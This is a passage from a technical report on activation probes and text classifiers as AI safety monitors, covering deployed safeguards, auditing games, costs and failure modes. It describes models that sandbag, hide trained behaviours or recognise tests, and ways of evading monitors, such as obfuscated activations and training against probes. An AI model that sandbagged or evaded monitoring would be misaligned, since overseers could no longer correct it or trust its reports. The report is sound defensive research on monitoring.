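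None of the eight models did better than chance. Most of the data come from two of them, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B. Over 11,216 pairs of altered and sham runs, their reports had an AUC of 0.5007, where 0.5 is chance.

Ferrara then trained linear probes on these two models' activations at layer 16, where the alteration took place. Each probe was trained on 144 examples and tested on 48 others. The probe for Qwen classified 46 of the 48 correctly (95.8 per cent), and the one for Mistral classified 36 correctly (75.0 per cent). With so few test cases, the Mistral probe's true accuracy could be from about 60 to 86 per cent. Probes at deeper layers made no mistakes, so the information they used was still present shortly before the model produced its answer.

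This is evidence of the first benefit, because the activations contained information that the models' answers did not. But only the probes had been trained on labelled examples of this alteration, so the comparison was uneven. When Ferrara gave a copy of Qwen similar training, it correctly reported all 100 new alterations and raised no false alarms in 100 sham runs. The model could therefore include this information in its answers, but ordinary training had not taught it to do so.

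The alteration also affected some kinds of output. Qwen gave the same yes-or-no answer in every usable run, but its stated confidence distinguished altered runs from sham runs with an AUC of 0.647. The alteration changed Qwen's next-token probabilities too. Ferrara measured an average Jensen–Shannon divergence of 0.234, which implies an average total variation distance of at least 0.23. A monitor that knew the normal probabilities for the same prompts could probably have detected many of the alterations. The study therefore shows that asking a model about its computation is a poor way to monitor it, but not that every output-only defence would fail.

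Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe a case that arose without anyone altering activations. They used their translator to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before Anthropic released it. In some tests, the translator's descriptions of the activations indicated that the model was treating the situation as a test, although it had not written that it was. They checked these findings with independent methods, such as changing the prompt and reading the activations in other ways.

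Such findings could help evaluators assess models that behave well only when they recognise a test. However, these are case studies, so they show that a translator can find information missing from the text, but not how often it does so or how often it is wrong.

### Probes and text classifiers in deployed safeguards

The largest comparisons concern a more ordinary task, stopping people from using chatbots to do harm. Anthropic's earlier safeguard had one classifier for prompts and another that read only the answers. Attackers got past the second with answers whose harmful meaning was clear only from the prompt. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) replaced both with a single classifier that reads the prompt and the answer together. Paid testers found 13 serious weaknesses in 695,000 attempts against the old system and 2 in 226,000 against the new one. The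 rate per attempt roughly halved, although with so few cases a drop this large would occur by chance about one time in four. The change was from output-only to input-output monitoring and needed no access to the model's internals, but it increased the safeguard's computation by half.

To reduce the computation needed, Cunningham and colleagues trained a linear probe on the activations of Claude Sonnet 4 and compared it with two text classifiers on about 7,000 attempts to obtain information about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They set every detector to refuse 0.1 per cent of conversations in WildChat, a public collection of real chats, so that none could catch more attacks by refusing more often.

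About 1.4 per cent of the attacks got past the probe. It did better than the smaller text classifier and almost as well as the larger one, built from Claude Haiku 4.5. The probe needs almost no extra computation because the model has already computed the activations. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe reading every layer of a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. Even a small language model with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, or roughly 21,000 times as many.

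The false positive rates are equal only for ordinary chats. The probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the text classifiers did, so it might flag a biologist's harmless requests more than 0.1 per cent of the time.

Averaging the probe's score with the Haiku classifier's worked better than using either alone, and better than combining the two text classifiers. The probe's mistakes overlapped less with the Haiku classifier's than the other text classifier's mistakes did. The activations may contain information missing from the text, or the probe may benefit from a better understanding of the same words, because it reads the activations of a model that is probably larger than either text classifier. A comparison with a text classifier built from Sonnet 4 itself would help to separate the two explanations.

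Cunningham and colleagues designed a production system that uses both methods. A probe checks every conversation with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and passes suspicious ones to a Haiku classifier, and the final score combines the two. They ran the system for a month on real traffic without letting it block anything. The probe passed on about 5.5 per cent of the traffic, and the whole system flagged 0.05 per cent of requests. It used about a fortieth as much compute as the single classifier that reads prompt and answer together. Testers found one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts. One is too few to show that the system is more robust than the single classifier.

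#### Google's probes for Gemini

Kramár and colleagues used probes and text classifiers to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The probes read Gemini 2.5 Flash's activations on the prompt, before the model answered. The text classifiers were Gemini models with written instructions for recognising such requests. The table shows the probe that selects the highest-scoring window.

| Detector | Ordinary coding requests flagged | Harmless long prompts flagged | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Attacks over several messages missed |
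|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | 0.7% | 1.2% | 8.6% | 3.0% | 26.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.7% | 0.2% | 11.4% | 55.4% | 27.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.3% | 0.7% | 8.6% | 6.1% | 13.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.2% | 0.2% | 16.0% | 13.4% | 20.9% |

Kramár and colleagues chose the probe's threshold to minimise a weighted total of errors, in which a false alarm on an ordinary request counted ten times as much as a missed attack. They did not set the detectors to equal false positive rates, but the probe and Flash Lite both happened to flag 0.7 per cent of ordinary coding requests, so the two can be compared fairly directly. The probe missed fewer attacks of all three kinds, and far fewer of the long ones. However, it also flagged six times as many harmless long prompts.

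Flash was better than the probe at recognising attacks that develop over several messages. Flash's weighted total error was 2.0 per cent, Pro's was 2.2 and the probe's was 2.6, but the probe cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run. Using the probe first and sending Flash only the 8 per cent of prompts to which it gave mid-range scores produced the lowest error, although the margin of uncertainty overlaps with that of Flash alone.

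The comparison favoured the probes because they had learned from labelled attacks, while the Gemini classifiers had only instructions. Cunningham and colleagues' comparison is fairer in this respect because they trained their text classifiers too. Google has since used the findings to deploy probes in public versions of Gemini. Both companies' results are good evidence that detection takes less computation with probes, but neither company designed its tests to find harm that the text did not show.

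### Whether probes give earlier warning

Cunningham and colleagues' probe scores every token, so it can interrupt an answer partway through. Their text classifiers can too, because they also process the answer as the model writes it. An attack counted as stopped if the detector raised an alarm at any point, even after the harmful part. The reported success rates therefore do not show which detector raised an alarm first.

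Cunningham and colleagues also trained the probe in a way that discourages prediction. Suppose two conversations begin with the same harmless passage and only one later becomes harmful. The labels apply to whole conversations, so ordinary training would push the probe towards a 50 per cent probability of harm throughout the shared passage. Cunningham and colleagues instead gave the most weight to the tokens with the highest scores, so the probe can rate the passage as harmless and respond when harmful content appears. This prevents many false alarms, but it trains the probe to detect present harm rather than predict later harm.

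None of these studies shows that probes give earlier warning than monitoring text. Google's probes act before the model answers, but so do the Gemini classifiers that read the same prompt. Ferrara's probes detected an alteration before the model replied, but the replies never revealed it, so there was no text-based alarm to compare the timing with.

A suitable test would set a probe and a text monitor to the same false positive rate and record the token at which each first raised an alarm. It would also record how much harmful text the model had written by then or, for an agent, which actions it had taken.

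### Audits with and without internal access

A deployed monitor checks for a known danger, but an auditor investigating a new model may have no idea what is wrong with it. Internal access should therefore be more valuable to the auditor, though the results so far are mixed.

In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025), one team trained five models for another team to examine. Two sandbagged on some tests. The other three performed honestly but had odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, that were meant to mislead the auditors. Anthropic's 2025 audit of a model with a hidden objective, which inspired the game, had no such decoys. Decoys matter because an auditor who flags every model will catch all the sandbagging ones but will also accuse the honest ones.

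The auditors had 160 person-hours and could read transcripts, try different prompts and use probes for deception. They classified only one of the five models correctly, missing one of the two sandbaggers and judging all three honest models to be sandbagging. Calling every model honest would have classified three correctly.

Transcripts failed partly because the first team had trained its sandbaggers to imitate a weaker model, which, according to Mahran's theorem, will defeat behavioural tests if the imitation is exact. The probes did better, correctly detecting deception by one sandbagger on many tasks. But they also responded to double negatives and other odd habits, and the auditors had no reliable way to tell which detections were correct. The probes' partial success is some evidence that activations contained information missing from the transcripts, but it wasn't enough for the auditors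 to win the game.

In a second phase, the auditors could train the models further. Training on a single correct example from a test restored the sandbaggers' full performance on that test. But this training sometimes improved honest models too, so improvement did not prove sandbagging, and the auditors still classified only two of the five correctly.

#### Cases where black-box tools did better

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) compared tools on a much larger scale. They built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or secret loyalty to a country, and trained them not to confess. An AI investigator based on Claude Haiku 4.5 could chat with each model and use one additional tool. It then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour and succeeded if any was right.

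With chat alone, the investigator succeeded in 35.5 per cent of its attempts. The best tools were black-box ones that used a second model to write many varied prompts. They raised success to between 51.6 and 58.0 per cent, depending on the prompting technique. Tools that read or changed activations helped with only some models. They raised average success from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on models that had learned their behaviour from documents about it and had the weaker of two kinds of secrecy training, but only from 33.5 to 34.4 per cent on models that had learned from example conversations instead. One tool that changed activations to try to make the model more honest reduced overall success to 22.3 per cent.

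These results show that internal access does not automatically help an auditor. They are weaker evidence about information absent from the output, because every hidden behaviour in AuditBench appears in the text once someone finds the right prompt. The task therefore favours tools that can try many prompts. The best black-box tools could keep generating new ones, whereas the tools that read activations, including the logit lens, used a fixed set of 50 general prompts. Giving both kinds of tool the same prompts would test more fairly what the activations add.

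The results also depend on the investigator. Sheshadri and colleagues found that some tools produced useful evidence that the investigator ignored, confused with noise or failed to turn into a correct guess, so a more capable investigator might get more out of the same tools. Because all 56 models had a hidden behaviour, the benchmark does not measure false positives.

The newer translators may be more useful to an auditor. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that AI investigators using their tool outperformed those using the alternatives when examining a deliberately misaligned model, and could succeed even without the model's training data. This is encouraging, but the result comes from one model, so it is a weaker basis for general conclusions than a result on 56 models.

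#### How the test models affect the result

Auditors test their tools on models that researchers have deliberately given a fault, and how researchers plant the fault can favour one kind of tool. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) planted three biases in medical models, including a tendency to diagnose women with rheumatoid arthritis. The more often a model's written reasoning included a statement of its bias, the more successful a black-box auditor tended to be (rank correlation 0.79). When the bias is stated in the reasoning, an auditor can read it there, so internal access adds little.

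Planting a fault in a model can also damage it in ways that hinder an auditor. One published set of models had learned to answer questions about buying a car with a single "yes" or "no". When asked to explain a decision, one of them gave no explanation, which made black-box auditing harder for a reason unrelated to concealment. The damage can also make internal tools less effective. Across 19 models with harmless planted quirks, the logit lens worked better on those that had kept more of their general knowledge, with a correlation of 0.76. Other differences between the training methods could explain part of this correlation.

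Tests on deliberately trained models can also overstate how well an internal tool works. Training a model on a narrow set of examples can leave traces in its activations that reveal the subject of the training, even when it processes unrelated text. A tool that succeeds by finding these traces may fail on a model whose fault arose gradually during ordinary training. Wang and colleagues therefore recommend checking that a test model still resembles the original in its knowledge, conversation, reasoning and activations. AuditBench reduces the problem by using several training methods, but its results differ so much between them that a single average is a poor guide to how a tool would perform on a real model.

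### Current practice

The case for reading activations becomes stronger if models write down less of their reasoning. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK government's AI Security Institute defines *monitorability* as how well people can tell what a system is doing and whether it is working as intended. It warns that some of the most useful monitoring techniques could become less effective as AI develops.

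Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. A monitor that reads only the text would have less information about how such models reason, even if nobody were attacking them.

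Anthropic has moved its interpretability research towards monitoring and investigations of unwanted behaviour. According to Lindsey, tools that translate activations into text now underlie monitors the company runs in production, but they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. That is reasonable given the published evidence. Case studies show that these tools can reveal something missing from a model's output, but an operator relying on them alone would also need to know what share of real problems they catch at a tolerable rate of false alarms.

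## The costs and limits of internal monitoring

Monitoring a model's activations takes little extra computation, but running a monitor in a live service still requires time, hardware and staff. The absence of an alarm is also weaker evidence of safety than one might hope.

### Computing costs

*SpectralGuard* estimates that the monitor adds about 18,400 operations per token to the 260 million that Mamba-130M itself performs. That is an increase of 0.007 per cent, though the paper states 0.02. Yet the monitor slowed generation by about 15 per cent. On a consumer graphics card, a batch of 32 texts of 100 tokens each took 402 milliseconds with the monitor and 350 without it.

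The count of operations is too low, since it covers one block of 16 numbers per layer and each layer has 1,536 such blocks. But even comparing every number in every layer would take only about 590,000 operations, or 0.2 per cent of the model's own work, so most of the slowdown must come from something else. The card can perform roughly 80 trillion operations a second, so the arithmetic for one token in each of the 32 texts should take about 0.1 milliseconds, but processing those tokens took 3.5. The card was probably idle for most of that time, until numbers arrived from memory or the next small operation started, and a monitor that collects values from 24 layers adds to both delays. Mamba is especially hard to monitor efficiently because Gu and Dao wrote its fast code to keep $A_t$ in the chip's small, fast memory without writing it out, so a separate monitor has to compute it again. Bonetto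 expects that building the monitor into the same code would bring the slowdown below 10 per cent.

CLASP needs more computation per document because it runs a second model. Le Mercier and colleagues report a speed of 1,032 tokens per second, or about 1.2 seconds for an average résumé, using under 4 GB of graphics memory and 32 processor cores. With one core, the speed drops to 129 tokens per second, or about ten seconds per résumé. At full speed, one machine could screen about 70,000 résumés a day, which is plenty for most employers. The memory figure is puzzling because Mamba-2.8B's weights alone take up 5.6 GB in the usual 16-bit format. The researchers must have used a more compact format or kept part of the model outside the graphics card.

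*Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) gives the best figures for a much larger model, Beam, which has 501 billion parameters. The probe that reads Beam's activations has about 350,000 parameters, and users receive each token only after the probe has scored it. When the probe shared one of the four graphics processors that ran Beam, throughput fell by 4.8 per cent with 64 simultaneous users, and the median wait for the first token rose from 288 to 385 milliseconds. Giving the probe a fifth processor cut the throughput loss to 0.6 per cent, but the extra processor meant that throughput per processor fell by about 20 per cent.

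An operator can avoid the wait by sending the text out before the score arrives. *Undercurrent* (Khatri, 2026) presents software for live models that supports both inline probes, which can stop a request before the next token, and asynchronous probes, which add no delay but may raise the alarm after the user has read the text. With an inline probe, the operator also has to decide whether the system should send the text unchecked ("fail open") or stop it ("fail closed") if no score arrives in time.

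Internal monitoring takes much less computation than having a second language model read everything. According to *Exstill* (2026), a paper on chip design, Anthropic's first classifiers added 23.7 per cent to the computation needed to serve Claude, while its newer system, in which a probe screens all traffic, adds roughly 1 per cent.

Training the probe takes further resources. Alfano and colleagues used more than a million passages, each labelled through several calls to a language model, and detection was still improving when they ran out of data. Kramár and colleagues found that training on long prompts took more than ten times the resources for similar results, so they trained on short prompts and looked for a design that would also work on long ones.

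### Upkeep

An operator may have to retrain a probe whenever the model changes. The two-activation probe from the previous section flags a text if $x_1 - x_2 + 1$ is above zero. Suppose an update swaps the two activations, and the later layers adjust so that the model's output stays exactly the same. The harmless texts, which had activations (1, 3) and (4, 6), now have (3, 1) and (6, 4), and both score 3. The harmful texts, (2, 2) and (5, 5), still score 1, so the probe now flags all four texts.

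A short round of further training probably moves a model's activations only a little, but a model trained from scratch need not arrange them as its predecessor did. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) describes activation monitors as tied to one checkpoint, or saved version of the model. When Cunningham and colleagues moved from experiments on Claude Sonnet 4 to a trial on Sonnet 4.5, their probe had to read the newer model's activations. A text classifier avoids this problem because text means the same whichever model wrote it.

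Thresholds can go out of date even when the monitored quantity keeps its meaning. If an update lowered the radius of every harmless prompt by 0.05 and a SpectralGuard operator left the threshold at 0.85, the false alarm rate would rise to what a threshold of 0.90 gave before the update. In the calibration test described earlier, that would be a rise from 6 to 57 per cent of harmless prompts.

A change in the users can also increase false alarms. With thresholds fixed in advance, Alfano and colleagues' probe flagged 0.56 per cent of harmless coding sessions but 5.7 per cent of harmless questions about cybersecurity. A service whose customers moved from coding to cybersecurity questions could see about ten times as many false alarms with the same model and probe.

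### Access

People outside the company that runs a closed model usually cannot monitor its activations. *Rogue AI Agents*, a post by an interpretability researcher, points out that a business customer can inspect the outputs, tool calls and logs, but has to trust the provider to monitor the activations. Customers who run an open-weight model can monitor the activations themselves. The same post reports that probes on two such models, GPT-OSS 20B and Gemma 3 27B, predicted the risk of an agent's next tool call with 90.3 and 88.5 per cent accuracy. Those figures are hard to judge without knowing how many of the calls were risky.

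Most third-party evaluations give auditors only black-box access, the same as customers have. Providers have reasons not to share activations. Nikolaou and colleagues recovered exact prompts from the activations at a single layer, so a file of activations can be as sensitive as the conversations that produced it, and deleting the text does not make the activations anonymous. Detailed activations could also help a competitor copy the model or an attacker study it.

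Activations also take up a lot of storage. In Cunningham and colleagues' example of a 27-billion-parameter model, 46 layers with 4,096 activations each produce about 377 kilobytes per token in 16-bit format. A 1,000-token conversation would therefore take 377 megabytes, compared with a few kilobytes for its text. Few operators will store that much for every user, so an auditor investigating a past incident will normally have to recompute the activations, which requires the weights and the complete input.

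As one compromise, the auditor could supply a probe, and the provider could run it and return only the scores, so the activations would never leave the provider. The auditor would have to trust the provider to run the probe on the right model and report every score, but could partly test this by mixing in prompts that should trigger the probe. Training the probe would still require access to activations, or a provider willing to do the training.

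### False alarms at scale

Suppose a service receives a million requests a day, of which 100 are attacks. It uses a monitor with the rates from SpectralGuard's main test, a recall of 98 per cent and a false positive rate of 6 per cent. The monitor catches 98 of the attacks but also flags 59,994 of the 999,900 harmless requests, so only about one alarm in 600 is real. If staff spent a minute on each alarm, the work would take about 1,000 hours a day, or 125 people working eight-hour shifts.

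Higher recall would barely help. Even if a monitor caught all 100 attacks, only one alarm in 600 would be real. For half the alarms to be real, the false positive rate would have to fall from SpectralGuard's 6 per cent to about 0.01 per cent. Establishing a rate that low with 95 per cent confidence would take a test on at least 30,000 or so harmless requests, even if none of them set off a false alarm. SpectralGuard's 6 per cent comes from 15 false alarms on 250 sentences, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 4 to 10 per cent.

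A second check can remove most of the false alarms. In Anthropic's trial, the probe passed about 5.5 per cent of traffic to the second check and the complete system flagged 0.05 per cent, so the second check confirmed fewer than one in 100 of the probe's alarms. The table applies a similar rate to the example, on the assumption that the second check confirms 0.9 per cent of the false alarms and 95 per cent of the real ones.

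| | Attacks flagged | Harmless requests flagged | Alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| First check alone | 98 | 59,994 | about 1 in 600 |
| After the second check | 93 | 540 | about 1 in 7 |

Staff could review 633 alarms a day in under 11 hours. The second check runs on only 6 per cent of the requests, so it can use about 16 times as much computation per request as a check on all traffic without using more overall.

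Adding the second check lets through five more attacks, on top of the two that the first check missed. A better second check could catch some of the five but neither of the two, because, as *Exstill* notes, the strong classifier checks only what the low-compute one flags. The first check should therefore flag generously. An extra false alarm at that stage uses some computation, but the user still gets an answer unless the second check makes the same mistake.

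The second check also has to be good at dismissing the false alarms that the first one produces. *Detecting High Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* describes a probe that classified "I took my food delivery via the emergency exit" as high-stakes, apparently because of one alarming word. A second probe trained on the same examples might well repeat the error, whereas a language model that reads the whole sentence should classify it correctly. The paper found that a probe followed by a language model did better than either alone.

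### What a silent monitor can prove

Staff can investigate an alarm, but they have nothing to investigate when a monitor raises none. Mahran's proof limits what they can conclude from the lack of an alarm. If a probe gives different readings for two inputs, the model must represent them differently. But if the readings are the same, the model may still represent the inputs differently, unless the probe preserves everything in the representation it reads.

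Ordinary probes discard most of the information in a model's internal state. The probe in the example gives a score of 1 to the states (2, 2), (5, 5) and (100, 100). A linear probe on a layer with 4,096 activations also reduces them to one number, so the state can change in 4,095 independent directions without affecting the score. The spectral radius can also be the same for different states, because it depends only on the slowest-fading number. A monitor can therefore show that a model distinguishes two cases, but failing to detect a difference doesn't prove that the model treats them the same.

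A linear probe can miss information even when it is applied to the right activations. Suppose a model represents harmful requests as (1, 0) or (0, 1) and harmless ones as (0, 0) or (1, 1). A probe with weights $w_1$ and $w_2$ and constant $b$ gives the two harmful activations scores that add up to $w_1 + w_2 + 2b$, and the scores of the two harmless activations have the same sum. The harmful scores therefore cannot both be above a threshold while the harmless scores are both below it. A small neural network could separate the four activations, so a linear probe's failure is poor evidence that a model lacks the information.

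Training labels also limit a probe. Alfano and colleagues used a language model to label conversations by reading them, and left passages unlabelled when its judgement remained uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues trained their probe on the scores of a text classifier built from Claude Sonnet 4. Both probes learned to detect from activations what another model had already detected in the text. They might generalise to harm that the text does not show, but their training does not encourage this. To train a probe to recognise a lost salary rule, developers would have to erase the rule themselves and label those runs, much as Ferrara did with altered activations.

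Inspecting more of the model helps, but it does not guarantee detection. For instance, a computationally efficient inspector with access to every weight can still miss a white-box undetectable backdoor.

### Attackers and training pressure

Adaptive attackers and models trained against activation monitors have both defeated them, although *Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses* reports that some monitor designs hold up better than others. Evading the monitors also made the model perform worse on a complex task, writing database queries, so a monitor that a determined attacker can get past may still make the attack less useful.

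Tests on recorded attacks provide little evidence about attackers who adapt to a monitor. Alfano and colleagues replayed successful attacks on Beam and found that their probe would have cut the success rate from 8.27 to 0.56 per cent. But the attacking system had worked against Beam without the probe, so it had no chance to adapt to the probe's verdicts. Even so, the probe missed at least one successful attack for 16 of the 88 kinds of harmful behaviour. Kramár and colleagues state that their methods do not much reduce the success of adaptive attacks.

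Developers can weaken a monitor by training a model against it, even when there is no attacker. Suppose a developer penalises the model during training whenever a deception probe raises an alarm. Training could lower the penalty by making the model honest, or by changing its activations so that the probe no longer recognises deception. Both outcomes produce the same low score, so the developer cannot tell from the probe which one occurred.

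Suppose the probe flags 95 per cent of deceptive answers and 1 per cent of honest ones. An honest answer is then about 20 times as likely as a deceptive one to go unflagged, so the absence of a flag is evidence of honesty. Now suppose that training against the probe lowers the rate for deceptive answers to 1 per cent as well. Both kinds of answer are then equally likely to go unflagged, so the absence of a flag is no longer evidence either way. The training might have made deception rarer, but the developer would need some other way to find out.

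Mahran predicts that, under enough pressure from a monitor, a model's encoding of hidden messages will come to vary only in ways that leave the monitor's score unchanged. The size of this problem for ordinary probes is uncertain. Alfano and colleagues cite evidence that written reasoning becomes less informative when developers optimise a model against a monitor of that reasoning. They leave open how well their own probe would withstand a model that tries to evade it, especially if developers also used the probe's scores in training. They are interested in trying such training.

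Keeping a second monitor out of training would preserve some independent evidence. Developers would have to keep it out of model selection too, because training ten versions of a model and releasing the one that sets off the fewest alarms also optimises against the monitor, though more slowly.

### When layers help

No single check covers everything, so developers combine them. OpenAI paused internal use of a new model after several incidents and rebuilt its safety system around "defense in depth", or several layers of protection. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*, the company uses activation classifiers alongside automated investigators that follow a model's reasoning and tool use.

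How much a second layer adds depends on whether it misses the same attacks as the first. The chance that both miss an attack is

$$P(\text{both miss}) = P(\text{first misses}) \times P(\text{second misses} \mid \text{first misses})$$

The table covers two monitors that each miss 10 per cent of attacks and flag 1 per cent of harmless requests. Its false alarm figures assume that the two monitors' false alarms are independent.

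| The system raises an alarm if | Attacks missed, independent misses | Attacks missed, identical misses | Harmless requests flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| either monitor does | 1% | 10% | 2% |
| both monitors do | 19% | 10% | 0.01% |

Only the first rule extends coverage, and only if the monitors miss different attacks. If they miss exactly the same ones, the second monitor catches nothing new and may still add false alarms. The second rule works like the two-stage check above, which reduces false alarms but misses more attacks. A system can use both rules by running several different low-compute monitors and passing any alarm to one thorough check.

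Output, input and internal checks probably miss different things. In the salary example, an output filter and a monitor of the hidden state catch different failures. An input filter might recognise a hostile phrase before the phrase erases the rule, but it would find nothing if a hardware fault had erased the rule instead. Cunningham and colleagues found that a probe complements a text classifier better than a second text classifier does, which is consistent with this.

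Combining a probe with a text classifier can lose its advantage if the two fail together. A probe trained on the classifier's scores may inherit its blind spots, even though the probe reads the model's activations rather than text. Heavy traffic can also disable every layer of defence at once if they all let requests through unchecked when the servers are overloaded.

Adaptive attackers also make it unsafe to estimate a system's combined miss rate by multiplying the miss rates of its monitors. Two monitors that each miss 10 per cent of the attacks in a test set may together miss anywhere from zero to 10 per cent of them. Even if they miss different attacks in that set, an attacker needs only one attack that both miss and will keep looking for it. Operators therefore need to test the complete system against attackers who know about every layer, and to publish how many attacks got past all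 the layers.
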